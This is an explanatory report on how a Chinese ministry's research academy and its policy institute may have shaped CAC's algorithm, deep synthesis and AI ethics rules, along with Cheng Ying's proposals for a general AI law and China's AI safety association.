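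Both drafts seem to have gone through the same process. One CAC bureau wrote the text and sent it to CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries. CAC published a draft for public comment, revised it and consulted the ministries again before issuing the final version. MIIT therefore probably had two chances to comment on each regulation, once before CAC published the draft and once after the public comment period. The academy or the institute could have helped MIIT prepare those comments without dealing with CAC. This would be an ordinary task for a ministry's research body, but there is no public record of it.

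### How much influence the academy had

In 2023 Sheehan wrote that the academy had become "particularly influential" among the think tanks in China's AI governance debates, and that its experts had worked closely with CAC. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a summary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, judges that the academy probably has a lot of influence over the AI industry through the AIIA. Influence over companies does not amount to influence over a regulator, but it can help if the regulator wants to know what companies will accept. Both judgements are about the academy, not its Policy and Economics Research Institute.

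The final rules resemble the committee's work. The companies' pledge included a right to choose, and the 2021 regulation lets users turn off recommendations. The pledge also called for a positive online culture, and the regulation requires companies to "actively transmit positive energy". But CAC's rules of December 2019 contained early versions of both ideas, and it is unclear whether the pledge came before them. The labelling of deepfakes is even weaker evidence of the committee's influence, since CAC required labels two months before the committee began collecting examples of the technology.

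For several other provisions, Sheehan found likely origins outside the academy:

| Provision | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| Control over what algorithms promote | The Party's and CAC's objections to Toutiao |
| Rights for workers whose schedules are set by algorithms | A magazine exposé on food-delivery drivers in September 2020, which drew on the work of Chinese sociologists |
| Ban on using algorithms for unfair competition | The State Administration for Market Regulation, which co-signed the final text |
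| The term "deep synthesis" | A May 2020 report by the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat |
| The algorithm registry | Possibly a legal scholar's proposal from 2016, or New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use |

The evidence is strongest for the workers' provision, because advisers who helped draft the regulation told Sheehan that the exposé and the public anger prompted it. The evidence on Tencent is more circumstantial. "Deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before Tencent's researchers proposed it as a less loaded term than "deepfake", but nobody has shown how it got into CAC's draft. The regulation may also have been broader than Tencent wanted, because its researchers had used the term for many kinds of AI-generated content and CAC covered nearly all of them, including text.

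The academy may still have been important. Sheehan thinks the committee let CAC get to know the technologies and try out possible technical and regulatory measures. If an adviser convinces a regulator that a test is practical, or that a proposal would never work, the final text may not show it. The academy probably had the most influence on practical questions like these, and much less on CAC's choice of what to regulate.

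Sheehan calls his method "reverse engineering". He starts with a finished regulation, breaks it into terms and requirements, and looks for earlier appearances of each. This can establish the order of events and rule out some explanations. It can also identify organisations that worked on a problem before the regulator acted, which helps predict later rules. It is much worse at separating the contributions of many advisers who read the same articles and attended the same workshops. It also misses advice that the regulator rejected and rules that an adviser talked it out of writing. Interviews with drafters can fill some of these gaps, although people who advise governments have reasons to exaggerate their part.

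### MIIT's plans and the AI ethics rules

There is less public evidence of the institute's influence on its own ministry than on CAC, though one might expect it to have more influence on the ministry. Xin's ITU biography is the only source that appears to connect a member of the institute with specific industrial plans, such as Made in China 2025.

The rules on AI ethics reviews, which are meant to identify ethical problems in AI research and products, are a more recent test. Sheehan dates the final regulation, which MIIT led, to 2025. However, in April 2026 Yao Yian (2026), in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, described a trial guideline from MIIT and nine other government departments as newly released, so Sheehan may have been referring to an earlier draft. The guideline encourages new ways of carrying out ethics reviews and the use of technical measures to prevent ethical risks.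 According to China Daily, China has since launched a pilot programme, starting in provinces and cities with national AI pilot zones.

It is unclear whether the institute helped to write these rules. The academy's centre for science and technology ethics would be at least as natural a source of advice. The rules' emphasis on technical measures could bring work to the academy's testing business.

At least one member of the institute had publicly discussed ethics reviews before MIIT's guideline came out. In May 2024 Cheng Ying (程莹) wrote that companies struggled to distinguish ethics reviews from the assessments required for large models, and that the two partly overlapped. She wanted a future AI law to set up a unified system.

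### Cheng Ying and the AI law

Cheng made this argument in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a forum on the proposed AI law in the social science journal of Beihang University in Beijing. She signed her contribution as a senior engineer at the Policy and Economics Research Institute, but it was part of an academic debate and not a statement by the institute or MIIT.

She argues mainly that China is catching up in AI and should not slow its companies by regulating them all in the same way. In her view, the law should set general principles and leave subjects such as self-driving cars and medical AI to separate legislation. Strict duties should apply only to high-risk uses and to certain foundation models (large models that other products build on), which regulators would identify by their use, capabilities and number of users. She cites the EU's AI Act, which places most of its duties on high-risk systems,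 and an American executive order that required disclosure only for models more capable than GPT-4. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Cheng also proposes:

- **Public support:** more research funding, tax relief for AI companies and their investors, and better ways to assess and reward AI researchers
- **Training data:** an exception that lets developers use copyrighted works without permission or payment if the use is transformative, does not interfere with the normal use of the work and does not unreasonably harm the author
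- **Liability:** a division of responsibility between the developers of foundation models and the companies that build on them, an exemption for open-source models, and protection for services that remove unlawful material after receiving notice
- **Small companies:** simpler filing procedures and help with the costs of testing
- **Coordination:** room in the law for a future body to coordinate the regulators

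Several of these ideas, including the copyright exception, also appear in the institute's November 2023 report on large models. Cheng supports the exception with research among companies. She reports that most Chinese developers were training on foreign open-source datasets because good domestic ones were slow to build and copyright kept valuable collections out of reach. Such research is probably one of the more useful things the institute can offer a ministry, since companies may speak more freely to researchers than to a regulator. It also tends to favour the companies' side, although Cheng's exception would still require developers to credit authors.

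The other contributors agreed with much of this. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law also wanted stricter duties for a defined group of important systems and exemptions for free open-source AI. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) proposed a "negative list" of activities that would need a licence, while services off the list would only have to register once they had enough users. Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law put more weight on security and wanted tight limits on facial recognition and on monitoring people's emotions at work or school. If a future law exempts open-source models, it will therefore be hard to tell whether the exemption came about because of Cheng, the institute or any of these scholars.

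The general AI law has made little visible progress. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would prepare a draft for China's legislature. Fujio Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, lists the full texts that scholars then published: a model law from a CASS project in August 2023, a competing draft from another group in March 2024 and a revised version of the model law that April. None of these is a government bill. No general AI law appears to have passed as of December 2026, and it is unclear whether the government is still preparing one. According to Sheehan's 2026 guide, ministries, CAC and NDRC have issued almost all of China's AI regulations.

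### More competition since 2023

The 2023 generative AI rules show how quickly other priorities can change a CAC draft. CAC published the draft alone in April, but the final version in July had seven signatories, including NDRC and MIIT, and was much friendlier to industry. Kawashima explains that it exempted organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, and relaxed a requirement that developers guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The institute's report on large models came out four months later, so it cannot have caused the change, though the institute's staff may have given similar advice privately.

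Now that NDRC informally coordinates AI policy, MIIT's advisers have to compete with those of another powerful agency. This could reduce the academy's influence, but it is less clearly bad for the institute. NDRC was already a client of Xin's in 2017, and an agency that plans the economy has obvious uses for a team that studies both economics and AI regulation. There is no public evidence of how much work the institute does for NDRC now.

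The academy also shares its international role, as one of several members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in Paris in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the association mainly represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes, though it also advises the government. Unlike the academy and some other members, it does not seem to test models itself. Tsinghua University is at its centre and provides its address and phone number. CCID, another MIIT body, is also a member. Singer and colleagues think the network structure lets the government avoid choosing a winner among these organisations, and they expect the association to matter mainly by raising its members' standing.

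The academy can still take the lead within this group. In July 2025 its then president, Yu Xiaohui, led the release of a set of AI safety commitments at the association's meeting in Shanghai, together with representatives of Tsinghua, CCID and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to an account on the security news site Secrss, they built on commitments the AIIA published in December 2024, adding international cooperation and the risks of the most advanced AI. The academy planned to work with the signatory companies on public disclosures and testing. It had used similar pledges and tests for recommendation algorithms in 2019, two years before CAC's binding rules, but it is too early to tell whether regulation will follow this time.
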